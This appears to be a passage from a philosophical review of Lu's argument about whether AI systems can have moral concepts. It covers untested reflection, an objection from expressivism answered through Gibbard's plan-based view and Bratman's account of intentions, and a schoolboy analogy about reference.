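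Reblitz-Richardson didn't test reflection. One could show a model two of its verdicts that conflict, such as excusing a doctor's comforting lie but condemning a friend's, and ask it to settle on a principle. One could then check whether it applied the principle to new cases and to its own choices. A model whose weights stay fixed could at most do this within a conversation, and Lu could reasonably say that this isn't revising a framework. His claim about reflection is plausible for now, but it rests more on a view of how training works than on any test.

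Lu also argues that expressivism fits AI badly, because an AI could meet his conditions without having the emotions or desires that moral words are supposed to express. This is a good objection to versions of expressivism based on emotions or desires, but it is less damaging to Gibbard's version, which is based on plans. Lu himself uses Michael Bratman's account, which treats intentions as parts of plans, to explain how an AI could have intentions without feelings. An AI that met the condition on intentionality would therefore have plans for its moral words to express, even if it felt nothing.

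Lu's conditions are stricter than the conditions for reference. Under them, a schoolboy who repeats his teacher's verdicts without ever asking whether they fit together has no ethics of his own. But his "wrong" still refers to whatever his teacher's does, and the teacher can correct him when he misapplies it.
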